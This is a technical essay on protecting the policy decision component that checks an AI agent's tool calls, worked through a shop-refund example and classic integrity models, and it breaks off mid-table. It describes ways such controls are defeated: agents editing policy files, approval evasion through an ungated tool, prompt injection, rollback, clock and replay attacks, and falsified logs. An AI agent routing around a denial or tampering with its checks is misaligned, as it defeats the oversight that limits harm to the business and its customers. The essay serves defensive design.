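# Protecting the component that decides what an AI agent may do

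## What the decision component is and why its integrity matters

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can send an email, change a database record or move money. Companies that deploy agents often do not want tool calls to take effect automatically, so they put separate software between the agent and its tools. This software, the decision component, checks each action the agent proposes against a set of rules and returns a verdict: allow, deny, or ask a person. The agent whose actions it checks is called the governed agent.

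Amazon sells a version of this arrangement through AWS, its cloud-computing business. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a gateway that intercepts the agent's requests to its tools and checks each one against the developer's policies before the tool runs. AWS's stated reason is that agents may misread business rules or act outside their intended authority.

The separation helps only as long as the decision component is sound. Anyone who can change the component, its rules or the information it uses can change every decision it returns. The component's integrity therefore has to be secured. Integrity means that only authorized parties have changed the code, data or decisions, and only in permitted ways.

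### One refund, from request to payment

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer customers. The agent may refund up to an order's price, and any refund above $200 needs a person's approval. A customer writes that a pair of headphones, bought for $140, arrived broken. The agent reads the message, finds the order and proposes refunding the $140, but no money has moved yet.

The proposal arrives at the enforcement point, the part that stands in the path of the action and carries out the verdict. Here it is a gateway in front of the payment system, and it alone holds the credentials that the payment system accepts. The gateway holds the proposal back and sends a request to the decision component, which has loaded the policy (the shop's two rules in machine-readable form) from a policy store. The proposal contains an amount, but the policy also refers to the order's price, so the decision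 component looks the price up in the shop's order database, which serves as a source of facts. For a proposed amount *a* and a price *p*, the policy comes to this:

- if *a* > *p*, deny;
- if *a* ≤ *p* and *a* > $200, ask a person;
- if *a* ≤ *p* and *a* ≤ $200, allow.

Because *a* and *p* are both $140, the verdict is "allow". The gateway releases the payment, and the proposal, facts, verdict and time are logged. If the headphones had cost $350, a proposal to refund the full price would have waited at the gateway until an employee approved it. A proposal to refund $400 on the $350 order would have been refused.

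Even two rules this simple leave room for mistakes. The policy looks at one refund at a time, so two refunds of $175 on the $350 order would both go through without a person's approval, unless the database also supplies the sum already refunded and the rules take account of it. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, treats this as a general weakness of policy engines that evaluate each request alone, since they can permit every step of a sequence that is not permitted as a whole. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains a smaller mistake, in a refund rule written in the policy language Cedar. The written requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the code permits only amounts below $500, so a refund of exactly $500 is not permitted. In mistakes like these, someone entitled to write the policy wrote it wrongly and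 the component applied it as written, so the component's integrity has not failed and protecting it from intruders does not correct the policy.

OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), an industry standard for writing access rules, names four of the parts in this story. The policy decision point, which is the decision component, evaluates the policy and returns a decision. The policy enforcement point requests decisions and enforces them. The policy administration point creates policies, and the policy information point supplies values such as the order's price. XACML's four possible results are Permit, Deny, Indeterminate and NotApplicable. None of them means "ask a person", so designers of agent systems have to add that option.

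*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) uses the same decision and enforcement points. The paper, Special Publication 800-207 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes networks in which no request is trusted merely because of where it comes from. It splits the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out by opening or closing the connection. Despite its name, NIST's policy administrator does not write policy, and it has little to do with XACML's policy administration point.

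### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

The idea of a checkpoint that every access has to pass is much older than AI agents. In 1972 a panel of specialists delivered a study to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the panel's view that the main unsolved threat was a malicious user with legitimate access who writes programs on the shared machine to subvert its controls. Barriers around the building and the phone lines don't stop such a user.

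The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a concept under which the system checks every reference by a program to data, to a device or to another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Whatever mechanism implements the concept has to meet three requirements:

1. It must be tamper proof. If someone can alter the mechanism, its verdicts are worth nothing.
2. The system must always invoke it. If some group of programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to be tamper proof and checkable themselves.
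3. It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness people can assure. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

Anderson applied these to a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, and so acted as a kind of reference monitor. But a program that needed input or output had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off. If the operating system is instead counted as the checking mechanism, that mechanism had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for complete analysis, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

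The panel considered such exercises weak proof of security, although Anderson added that no attack team known to the panel had yet failed. A successful attack reveals a flaw, but an unsuccessful one doesn't show whether the system is secure, because the result depends so heavily on who was attacking. For the same reason, surviving a round of testing doesn't show that a decision component is secure.

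The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software whose failure would break the security policy. "Trusted" here means that the system depends on these parts, whether or not they are trustworthy. For the refund policy, the base includes the decision component, the gateway, the policy store, the order database, the operating systems and processors beneath them, and the tools that install updates. The agent is outside the base because the policy still holds even if the agent's model proposes a $4,000 refund for the headphones.

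That boundary depends on the design. If the decision component took the order's price from the agent's proposal instead of the database, the agent would be part of the trusted computing base, and the separate component would lose much of its purpose.

A small base is easier to check, partly because reviewers are likely to miss fewer faults in it. Suppose, for illustration, that careful reviewers overlook one fault in every thousand instructions. A base of 250,000 instructions would then keep 250 faults, and a base of 2,000 would keep two. Reviewers also have to repeat their work after each change, and the most thorough method, mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, takes far more work as programs grow. The trusted computing base includes whatever the decision component runs on, so a rule evaluator of 2,000 instructions on a general-purpose operating system has a large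 base even if the evaluator itself is flawless.

### Tampering, bypass and deception

A forbidden refund can go through in several ways, and they call for different defences.

Tampering means changing the decision component or its policy, for instance by raising the approval limit from $200 to $20,000. In a bypass, the action takes effect without going through the decision component, for instance when the agent finds a second set of payment credentials and calls the payment system directly. Deception means giving the component false inputs without altering or bypassing it. If someone changes the recorded price of a $20 cable to $190, an intact component with a correct policy will allow a refund of $190.

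Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be tamper-proof addresses tampering, and the requirement that the system always invoke it addresses bypass. Amazon's gateway shows why the second requirement matters, because it checks only the traffic that passes through it and can't check an agent that reaches the payment system by another route. Deception is harder to match to a requirement. The panel stated that the reference monitor presupposes reliable identification of users, protected communications, physical security and working hardware, and it left those to other measures. A false price in a database is largely a problem for other measures too, since the mechanism can meet all three requirements and still approve a payment based on that price.

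### Hashes and signatures

Many of the defences rely on two cryptographic tools. The first, a cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. If an intruder changes the 200 in the refund policy to 2000, the new hash bears no resemblance to the old one, and a program that kept the old hash can detect the change by computing the hash again. The old hash has to be stored somewhere the intruder cannot write, because this check cannot detect the change if the intruder replaces both the policy and the stored hash.

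Digital signatures remove most of that difficulty. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign the policy, the signer's software computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signature matches this exact file and was made with the private key. An intruder who edits the policy cannot make a matching signature without stealing the private key. The decision component still needs a genuine copy of the public key, and it has to check the signature.

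A valid signature also doesn't prove that the rules are good or current. If the shop lowers its approval limit from $500 to $200, the old $500 policy still has a valid signature, so it will pass the check if someone puts it back in place (a rollback). Some processors use the same tools to sign hashes of the software running on the machine with a key they hold, so that a remote party can verify what is there. This is called remote attestation.

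### Why a fault here is worse than a fault in an agent

Suppose the shop runs 40 copies of its agent, and each handles 25 conversations a day with at most one refund in each. If one copy goes wrong and tries to refund everyone who writes in, an intact decision component limits it to 25 × $200 = $5,000 a day without a person's approval, and no refund can exceed the cost of the order. If all 40 agents work properly but the decision component is altered to allow everything, the limits on all 1,000 daily conversations disappear at once. Only the agents' own good behaviour then prevents a persuasive customer from getting an improper refund.

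The comparison is slightly oversimplified because 40 copies of one model share its weaknesses, so a message that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. These shared weaknesses make the decision component more important. An intact component limits unapproved refunds to $200,000 even if every copy fails on the same day, but a corrupted one sets no limit.

Rose and colleagues make a similar argument about company networks in which the policy engine and the policy administrator must approve every connection between resources. An employee with access to the engine's rules can disrupt the whole enterprise by making an unapproved change or a mistake. A compromised policy administrator can allow access to resources that the rules would have blocked. They recommend configuring and monitoring both components properly, and logging every configuration change so that auditors can examine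 it.

In this design the policy engine logs its own decisions, so a corrupted engine can falsify the record of what it allowed. Suppose it allows a $5,000 refund on the $140 headphones. It can also write an entry that gives the price as $5,000 and names an employee who approved the payment. An auditor who compares that entry with the policy will find nothing wrong. Only a check against an independent record, such as the original sale, would expose the false entry. Sealing log entries cryptographically does not help, because a seal reveals later changes and this entry was false from the start.

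Some recent agent designs centralize control even further. Tallam proposes a "reasoning plane" that makes every policy decision about an agent's actions and produces a single evidence record, replacing separate decisions and logs for network, identity, endpoint and data controls. This addresses a real problem, because four controls that each see only part of an action may each permit it even when the whole action exceeds the agent's authority. Whether one decision point is safer than several is a separate question. The threat model assumes that the reasoning plane is inside the trust boundary, and it leaves compromise of the plane for separate discussion, outside the seven threats the architecture addresses. The architecture's protections against those threats therefore hold only if the decision component is secured separately.

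### What changes when the governed party is an AI agent

Ordinary access control mostly governs people working through a browser or an office program. If the system refuses a clerk's refund, the clerk will normally ask a manager, and cannot rewrite the authorization server because it runs on a machine the clerk never logs in to. Many AI agents, however, can write and run code. They often run on the same machine as the software that checks them, sometimes under the same user account, in which case the policy may be an ordinary file that the agent can edit.

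Such an agent is in much the same position as the malicious user of 1972, and one of the panel's distinctions also applies to it. Anderson thought that existing machines could support a secure query system, provided that the system checked every reference to the database and that users could only run queries, not write programs. The systems of the day could not contain users who could write general programs. A refund agent whose only tool is a form with an order number and an amount resembles the query user. If the same agent has a command line on the server that hosts the decision component, the shop faces the harder problem of containing a user who can program, even though the refund policy has not changed. Restricting the agent to the form does not remove every risk, since Anderson warned that the builders of a query system could still leave a hidden trap door in it.

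An agent may also treat a refusal as an obstacle to its task. The model receives a denial as text, much like an error message, and developers train agents to get past errors by trying something else. The alternative is often harmless, such as a smaller refund within the limits, but it may be a $350 store credit issued through a different tool that no approval rule mentions. Tallam lists this as "approval evasion" and traces it to rules that require approval for a named action. The proposed fix is to require approval for the underlying capability, here giving away more than $200 of the shop's money by any route. The agent can do all this without malice, so a defence that works only against hostile intent would miss it.

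The separation between the governed party and the administrator can also fail. Rose and colleagues noted in 2020 that enterprises were already deploying AI and other software agents to manage security and giving them access to the policy engine. They called how such agents should prove their identity an open issue. A software agent may need only one stored key where a human administrator would need several proofs of identity, and an attacker who can interact with the agent might trick it into granting wider access. If the shop lets an agent maintain the refund rules, a customer's message that misleads the agent could change the policy for every order.

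## Threat models for the decision component

A threat model states who might attack a system, what they might corrupt, and which parts the designers assume are sound. A decision component relies on many things an attacker could corrupt. The shop's $140 refund, for example, depended on a program, two rules, a recorded price, several cryptographic keys, a clock and a working network connection. Researchers have mostly studied these weaknesses in agent systems by reasoning from a design to the ways it could fail. Such analysis can show that an attack would work given the necessary access, but not how often attackers get that access.

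### What an attacker can corrupt

The most direct target is the program that evaluates the rules. An intruder could add a condition to it that allows every refund to one customer account. The shop's policy would be unchanged and its signature would still be valid, so an employee who reviewed it would find nothing wrong. Comparing the program's hash with a known good one would reveal the change, but something other than the altered program has to make the comparison.

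Changing the policy takes less skill, because the policy is text that people routinely edit. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore counts the policy as part of the trusted computing base. Deleting a rule can do as much damage as altering one, depending on the default. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that checks an agent's actions against rules written in the logic language Datalog. FORGE blocks an action if any denial matches it, allows it if only a permission matches, and otherwise applies a default set by the deployer. If the shop's default is to allow, an intruder who deletes the rule against refunding more than the order's price removes that limit. If the default is to deny, deleting the rule that permits refunds only stops refunds.

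The facts the policy consults raise a similar problem, because Datalog treats any fact missing from the database as false. If a rule denies a refund when the shop has already refunded the order, an attacker who deletes the record of the first refund can get a second. But deleting facts can't defeat a rule that denies a large refund unless an employee has approved it, since a missing approval leads to a refusal.

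In *VeriWeave Govern*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) present a decision service for company agents that sends an otherwise allowed action to a human reviewer if evidence required by a rule is missing or fails the service's checks. They argue that withholding evidence can therefore never get an action allowed that would not otherwise have been. The argument covers only requests that match no prohibition, so it doesn't rule out an attacker getting an action allowed by erasing the fact that would have triggered a prohibition. The service also doesn't protect against a false fact in the right form, such as a database entry that lists a $20 cable at $190.

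Stored state is what the component keeps from earlier decisions, such as the sum already refunded on each order. An attacker who restores yesterday's backup of that sum can collect today's refunds again, even if the program, the policy and the prices are all correct. An attacker may not need to break in if the component keeps a separate total for each conversation. A customer can then ask for $175 today and another $175 tomorrow on the same $350 order, and no employee will review either request. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a security design for agents that delegate work to one another, assumes that attackers do not operate across sessions. Two requests that arrive together can have the same effect within a single day, because the component will allow both if it reads a total of $0 for each before recording either.

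The effect of a compromised key depends on which key it is. A thief with the private key that signs policies can write a policy that passes every signature check. An intruder who replaces the component's copy of the public key can do the same without stealing anything, because the component will then accept policies that the intruder signs. A thief with the gateway's payment credentials can make payments without the component's approval.

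Rules that mention time depend on an accurate clock. If the shop accepts refund requests for 30 days after delivery, an attacker who sets the clock back can make last year's orders eligible again, and can also revive an expired approval. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, make the time an explicit input to every decision in their specification, EBL-Core, but leave it to whoever deploys the system to supply a trustworthy clock. A clock that never runs backwards would prevent an attacker from setting the time back, but an attacker who can halt it could still keep a one-hour approval from expiring.

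The verdict is also exposed on its way to the gateway. An attacker on that connection could change "deny" to "allow", or attach the unaltered "allow" for $140 to a payment of $1,400. Replaying an old "allow" could release the same refund twice. Wu and colleagues include substitution, replay and races between two uses of one permission among the attacks their design must withstand.

A related weakness is that two programs may interpret the same proposal differently. If the decision component interprets "14000" as cents and the payment system interprets it as dollars, the shop pays $14,000 when the component approved only $140. *Faramesh* (2026), another control layer for agents, includes changing how an action is written in its list of attacker methods. Its trusted base therefore includes the program that converts each action to a standard form before the decision.

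An attacker who can't alter the decision component may still be able to attack its availability by crashing it or flooding it with requests. If the shop has set its gateway to let payments through when no verdict arrives, crashing the component gets a payment through as effectively as corrupting it.

### Who might do it

These designs mainly defend against the agent they govern. Palumbo and colleagues assume that the agent may attempt any action, which is sensible for an agent that can write code. However, they exclude policies that authorize actions capable of compromising the monitor, including changes to the policy or to process state. That makes a suitable policy hard to write. If the agent may run scripts on the machine that hosts the monitor, the policy writer has to rule out every script that could edit the policy file, and inspecting commands is an unreliable way to do that. Running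 the monitor where the agent's tools can't reach it is more practical.

Anyone whose words the agent reads can try to steer it by planting instructions in the text, which is called prompt injection. *Bounded Agents* treats all such text as data and never as authorization, so a customer who writes "your manager has approved this" gains nothing. But some policies depend on information that only the customer has. If the shop waives the return of goods that arrive broken, the decision depends on the customer's claim that the headphones were broken. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that evidence in EBL-Core is valid if it meets the declared requirements, even though it may be false.

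Administrators are harder to classify because they are entitled to change the policy. An administrator could raise the approval limit to $20,000 at noon, let a friend's refund through, and restore the old limit at one o'clock. If that administrator holds the signing key, both versions of the policy carry valid signatures. *Faramesh* places privileged human operators outside its trusted computing base, but also states that it does not attempt to protect against their misuse of privileges. These positions conflict because, on the usual definition, an operator whose misconduct can break the policy is part of the trusted computing base.

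*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) sketches a separate monitor and gate to block actions that an AI system must never carry out, which it compares to the forbidden tree in Genesis. Changing the policy and approving a restart after a stoppage would be separate roles, subject to outside audit. The proposal is conceptual, and Ahn reports no implementation.

A developer who skips the check usually means no harm. For example, a developer facing a deadline might give the agent a second refund tool that calls the payment system directly, so the decision component never receives the refunds proposed through that tool. Wu and colleagues list control over every route to the payment as something a deployment must supply itself. Tallam calls for seven points of intervention, from when the agent forms a plan to when the system seals its record, but concedes that only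 the tool call is available in every agent runtime.

Developers can also mislead users by claiming that an agent has a safety check when it doesn't. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) addresses this threat by using remote attestation to let users check which guardrail program ran.

A supplier can change the decision component through an update. The shop probably didn't write its own rule evaluator, and a malicious release could change the evaluator's verdicts at every company that installs it. The supplier's signature confirms where the release came from, but not what the program does. Tallam's five kinds of adversary include a compromised connector or tool, which could return a false order price, but not a compromised supplier of the decision component.

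The owner of the machine can do nearly all of these things. Control of the hardware lets them alter the program in memory, restore an old disk, set the clock and read the keys. Ordinary security software offers little protection because it runs on the same machine. A shop that runs the component on a server it owns has little reason to worry about this threat. The threat matters more to a shop that rents its server from a cloud provider, and to a customer or regulator who must rely on the shop's word about which rules it enforces.

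### What published designs assume

Nine designs from 2026 differ in what they trust and in what they leave to others.

| Design | What it assumes to be sound | What it excludes or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tallam (Five-Plane) | The reasoning plane, which makes every decision; signatures; detection of altered records | Hardware attestation, side channels, denial of service |
| Mohsenzadegan and colleagues (VeriWeave Govern) | Governance service, policy repository, identity source, keys, evidence connectors | Compromise of any of these |
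| Wu and colleagues (EBL-Core) | Trusted inputs, the root policy, the programs that verify decisions and issue permissions, control of every route to the action | Truth of the evidence; correctness of the root policy |
| Palumbo and colleagues (FORGE) | The monitor, the interception of actions, the record of what influenced them, a faithful policy | Policies that permit actions able to compromise the monitor |
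| *Bounded Agents* | Identity provider, decision and enforcement points, signed policy, approval service, evidence store | Attacks across sessions; forged signatures |
| *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* | Host operating system, isolation, policy, reference monitor | Whether the policy captures what people intended |
| *Faramesh* | Standard-form converter, decision engine, log; endpoints that carry out its decisions | Misuse by privileged operators; the inside of tools |
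| Ahn (safe-stop protocol) | To be stated for each deployment | Any unconditional guarantee if the gate or the signing root falls |
| *Proof-of-Guardrail* | The attesting hardware and its maker's verification key | The developer's private agent stays hidden from users |

Seven of the nine papers assume that the decision component is intact, though nine papers are too few to show what the whole literature does. Ahn instead requires each deployment to state whether an attacker could compromise the gate, the signing key, a privileged operator or the operating system's kernel, and offers no unconditional guarantee if the gate or the signing root is compromised. Proof-of-Guardrail is the only one of the nine whose central purpose is to give an outsider evidence that the checking program ran unaltered, and it does so by relying on hardware instead of the developer.

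The assumption is reasonable in itself. Every security argument takes something as given, and a paper about how to combine rules can leave the protection of servers to others. Tallam defends this division of labour, arguing that the architecture turns several new problems into old ones, such as key management and secure logging, which specialists have studied for decades. Tallam also grants that the architecture doesn't solve these older problems.

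Those older protections may not hold when the governed party is an agent. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues expect "conventional platform security" to protect the governance service. That is reasonable if the agent can reach the service only by submitting structured requests over a network, but much less so if the agent has a command line on the same server and can edit the policy file. The designs' guarantees depend on these protections holding, which is hardest to ensure for agents with the most powerful tools.

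*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) found little research on slow or dormant attacks against the top three layers of an agent system: coordination among agents, the surrounding ecosystem of tools and suppliers, and governance. Chu sorted 116 papers by the layer they concern, from the underlying model up to governance, and by how quickly the attack unfolds. Some papers fit more than one category, which gave 144 placements, and only nine of these (6.3%) concerned slow or dormant attacks on the top three layers. In a slow attack of this kind, an attacker might persuade the shop to add one harmless-looking exception to its refund policy each month. The exact share is uncertain because Chu did all the sorting alone and the search largely missed vendors' advisories and conference talks.

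Chu also argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. If so, a decision component won't detect changes to its own policy by checking the agent's proposals, however carefully it does so. But a control can still prevent harm from an attack it can't detect. For example, a refund gate with no information about instructions planted in the agent's memory will still refuse a $400 refund on a $350 order.

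### One decision point or several

Tallam's Five-Plane architecture deliberately concentrates decisions in its reasoning plane. For each proposed action, this plane bases its decision on the chain of people and agents whose authority the agent acts under, the agent's current plan, the session's state and the history of earlier decisions. It then sends instructions to four existing sets of controls, which cover the network, identities, the machines that run agents, and data. Those controls carry out the decision and report back.

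The argument for this arrangement is that separate deciders each have only partial information. Suppose a supervising agent with authority to refund up to $50 passes the headphones case to a refund agent whose limit is $200. The identity control checks only the refund agent's identity and limit, so it permits the $140 refund. The network control permits a connection to the payment system, and the data control permits reading the order. Each decision is correct given the information available to that control, but the supervising agent has obtained a refund it had no authority to give. Under Tallam's rule, a chain of agents has only the authority that every member holds, which is $50 here, so a decider with information about the whole chain refuses the refund. Tallam supports the general claim with structural argument and worked cases, not formal proof.

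Tallam concedes that compromise of the reasoning plane "would be catastrophic". The proposed safeguard is that the plane is deterministic, so an auditor can rerun a recorded decision. If the recorded policy and authority don't produce the recorded verdict, something has gone wrong. Tallam acknowledges that this works only if the integrity of the records depends on something outside the plane.

Even then, the safeguard detects a bad refund only after the money has been paid out, and it misses a falsified entry like the one for the $5,000 headphones, where the recorded inputs support the recorded verdict.

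Separate deciders limit this kind of damage. If all four controls must agree, an intruder who takes over one can remove its checks but not those of the other three. In the Five-Plane design, the four controls mostly carry out decisions made elsewhere, but they still give some protection because an action stops if it conflicts with a control's own constraints. For example, a $1,000 payment limit in the network or data controls would still apply if the reasoning plane were corrupted.

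Tallam's argument is against deciders that see different parts of the case. It doesn't count against three deciders that each see all of it and then vote. Suppose each has a probability *p* = 0.01 of wrongly allowing a given forbidden refund, the failures are independent, and the gateway pays if at least two of the three allow it. The refund goes through if exactly two deciders fail or if all three do:

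*P* = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 0.000297 + 0.000001 = 0.000298

That is about 34 times lower than the 0.01 for a single decider. Requiring all three to agree would lower it further, to 0.000001, but would block more legitimate refunds. If each decider also wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate refunds, again independently, a unanimous rule blocks 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, of them, compared with about 0.03% for the two-of-three vote.

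These figures depend heavily on the deciders failing independently. Suppose each decider still fails with probability 0.01, but the three share some code, and a fault in it makes them all fail together with probability 0.001. The vote gives no protection against the shared fault, so the chance of a wrongful payment can't fall below 0.001. Adding the remaining independent failures brings it to about 0.00124, roughly four times the earlier figure. If all three run the same program and every failure comes from that program, the probability returns to 0.01, the same as with a single decider.

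Three deciders written by separate teams can still fail together if they share a policy. An intruder who changes the limit to $20,000 in the store from which all three load their rules will get a unanimous "allow". The same happens if all three take the price from one corrupted database. An attacker who controls the part that counts the votes also controls the outcome. A failure probability such as 0.01 describes accidental faults better than attacks, because an attacker who has found a flaw in one decider will look for similar flaws in the other two.

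Separate implementations still offer some protection against a corrupted program. Wu and colleagues pair the program that makes the decision with a separately written verifier that checks whether the verdict follows from the recorded policy, evidence and time. Correct implementations must agree on the same inputs, so a disagreement is a sign that one of them is faulty. However, the verifier uses the same policy and evidence, so it would miss an error in either. Running both programs is unlikely to take too much computing time. A decision in Tallam's test program took between 5 and 15 microseconds on average, although the test left out the real data controls, which would probably be slower. Most of the work would be in writing separate programs and maintaining separate sources of policy and facts.

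Adding deciders therefore helps most when they differ in the things an attacker is likely to corrupt. For the shop, a second decider that gets prices from the original sales receipts would probably add more protection than two more copies of the first decider that query the same database.

### When refusing is dangerous

All the deciders may also stop responding. For a refund, the gateway should then fail closed, meaning that it pays nothing until it receives a verdict. A customer waits a few hours for $140, and the shop can apologize for the delay. If the gateway instead paid whenever no decider responded, an attacker who could crash them all could collect unlimited refunds.

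A decision component can fail closed without refusing every unfamiliar action. VeriWeave Govern refuses actions that match a prohibition and sends those that no rule covers to a person. Unusual but legitimate requests can then still be approved, provided the reviewers have time. An attacker who submits hundreds of odd requests could fill the queue, and Tallam warns that people who receive too many approval requests with too little context start approving them automatically.

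Tallam's own design also fails closed by default. Some controls must succeed before an action goes ahead. For less sensitive actions, however, others may report later, and the system tries to undo the action if they fail. Tallam admits that some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. A refund may also be impossible to undo once the customer has withdrawn the money from the bank.

Stopping a refund is safe because nothing gets much worse while the money stays where it is. Stopping is often unsafe in physical systems. If a car's gateway blocks every new steering command at motorway speed, the car keeps its last course into the next bend. Braking to a halt in the middle lane may cause the collision that the check was supposed to prevent. Or suppose an agent controls a pump delivering a drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure. If the pressure falls and the decision component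 doesn't respond when the agent proposes a higher rate, refusing the change leaves the patient on too low a dose, and switching off the pump would be worse.

Ahn points out that blindly stopping a vehicle, medical device or other critical service can create a new safety hazard. Ahn proposes defining a safe state for each field in advance and limiting how long the system may take to reach it. An office system might cancel a transaction or withdraw a credential, while a car or medical device would switch to a verified backup controller or a restricted mode. The idea comes from runtime assurance, an older engineering approach in which a simple, well-checked controller takes over when a more capable but less trustworthy one is about to leave its safe limits. Ahn has not tested the protocol and gives no verified figure for how quickly the switch would happen.

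The backup controller becomes part of the trusted computing base, so it needs the same protection as the decision component, and it has to work when other parts of the system have failed. It also gives attackers a new reason to flood the decision component with requests. An attacker who can't change its verdicts may still be able to stop it from responding at a chosen moment, and so force a car into its restricted mode in the middle of a busy junction.

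## Formal integrity models applied to the decision component

Designers who leave the decision component to ordinary platform security are relying on ideas that computer scientists developed in the 1970s and 1980s. Some of those ideas are integrity models, which state exactly who may read or change what. If a system follows such a model's rules, people can prove that certain kinds of corruption will not happen. The best-known model is hard to apply to the shop's refund gate, because the gate has to read untrusted requests in order to judge them.

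### Biba's integrity levels

In MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), Kenneth Biba set out several policies for the kind of secure shared computer that Anderson's panel had wanted for the US Air Force. Every active program (a subject) and every store of data (an object) has an integrity level. An object's level reflects how much damage its sabotage could do, and a subject's level reflects how far people trust its user not to do such damage. Writing *i*(*x*) for the level of *x*, the policy that people now usually mean by "the Biba model" has three rules:

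- a subject *s* may read an object *o* only if *i*(*s*) ≤ *i*(*o*), so it never reads from below;
- *s* may change *o* only if *i*(*o*) ≤ *i*(*s*), so it never writes upward;
- *s* may call another subject *t* only if *i*(*t*) ≤ *i*(*s*).

The rule against writing upward stops an untrusted program from altering the policy. The rule against reading downward stops a less obvious kind of sabotage, in which a trusted program reads corrupted data or runs a malicious library routine and does the damage itself.

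Biba proved that the two rules together prevent information from passing from one object to another with a higher integrity level, however many programs handle it on the way. Suppose a program *s*₁ reads object *o*₁ and writes object *o*₂, then *s*₂ reads *o*₂ and writes *o*₃, and so on. At each step *i*(*o*ₖ₊₁) ≤ *i*(*s*ₖ) ≤ *i*(*o*ₖ), so the last object can't have a higher level than the first.

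The same reasoning applies to a file's location. A program finds the policy by its path, so anyone who can rename a folder on that path can substitute another file without touching the original. Biba therefore required each folder to have at least the integrity level of everything inside it. Locking the policy file does not protect the policy if the agent can write to the folder above.

Another of Biba's policies, the low-water mark, lets a subject read objects at a lower integrity level but lowers the subject's own level when it does. After subject *s* reads object *o*, the new level of *s* is the smaller of *i*(*s*) and *i*(*o*). Biba thought this policy had "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice. A program can lose the ability to change objects it needs just by reading a lower-integrity object, and only a restart restores its level. He recommended the strict rules instead.

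Some recent defences use the low-water mark to reduce the agent's authority. *ClawMMU* (2026), a memory system for agents, gives each derived memory the lowest authority of its inputs and lets only the owner raise it. *Kairos* (2026), a monitor that can't see inside the model, treats anything the agent writes as if it may depend on everything the agent has read so far. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains in Biba's terms that an agent that has read untrusted data drops to a lower level and may no longer authorize a high-integrity action. The decision component can't follow this rule because it has to keep its authority after reading what the agent wrote.

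### Labelling the refund

Two levels are enough for the $140 refund.

| Part | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision component, policy and gateway | High | Sabotage would remove the limits on every refund |
| Order database | High | It supplies the price and the sum already refunded |
| Customer's message | Low | Anyone can write one |
| Agent | Low | It acts on what customers write |
| Proposed refund | Low | The agent wrote it |

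Other designs assign integrity levels differently. *AgentArmor* (2025), which analyses records of agent runs, gives the parameters of a tool call high integrity by default and the data that tools return low integrity. A refund amount is a parameter, so it would get high integrity by default, but here it has low integrity because the agent chose it after reading a customer's message.

With these labels, the refund goes wrong as follows:

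1. The customer's message is low, so the low agent may read it.
2. The agent writes a proposal to refund $140. The proposal is also low, so this is allowed.
3. The decision component needs the amount. It is high and the proposal is low, so the strict rules forbid it to read the proposal. They also forbid the agent to call the component. No refund can ever get a verdict.
4. Under the low-water mark, the component may read the proposal, but doing so makes the component low.
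5. It works out that $140 is within the limits. Being low, it may no longer send a verdict to the high gateway or add $140 to the order's high refund total.

Restarting the component for every request doesn't help, since it has to read each proposal before ruling on it. Having another program relabel the proposal as high-integrity doesn't help either, because that program would have to read the proposal first and would face the same problem. Permanently lowering the component's integrity level would be worse, since the agent could then write to it.

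*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) avoids the low-water mark in a different way. A second agent reads the untrusted text and returns its result in a sealed form, which the main agent can pass on unopened without lowering its integrity level. This is useful for forwarding a message, but it doesn't help the decision component, which has to read an amount to compare it with a limit.

The ring policy in Biba's report is more promising. Integrity levels stay fixed, and a subject may read data at any level but may not write to a higher one. The agent can leave its proposal in a low-integrity mailbox, and the component can read it there while keeping its high integrity level. But as Biba pointed out, the program itself then becomes responsible for not letting bad input corrupt it. A Purdue University lecture summarizes the policy's assumption as trust that subjects process their inputs correctly.

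Biba faced this problem in his own design, because the protected core of an operating system takes arguments from the untrusted programs that call it. He advised copying the arguments into protected memory on entry and validating the copy. If the decision component instead checked the amount in memory it shared with the agent, the agent could change $140 to $1,400 between the check and the payment.

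### Clark and Wilson's certified procedures

David Clark and David Wilson made correct handling of input a formal requirement in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They started from commercial practice, where preventing fraud and accounting errors matters more than keeping secrets. A clerk, for example, may write to the ledger only by recording a sale or a payment on a form that keeps the books balanced.

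The Clark-Wilson model calls data whose integrity matters constrained data items. In the shop, these are the policy, the order records, the refund totals and the log. All other data, including the customer's message and the agent's proposal, are unconstrained data items. Only approved programs, called transformation procedures, may change constrained items. Integrity verification procedures check that constrained items are in a valid state. Nine rules connect these parts. The certification rules (C) describe what people must establish about the programs, and the enforcement rules (E) describe what the system must do while it runs.

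| Rule | Requirement | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Verification procedures must ensure that constrained items are valid | A nightly check compares each refund total with the payments made |
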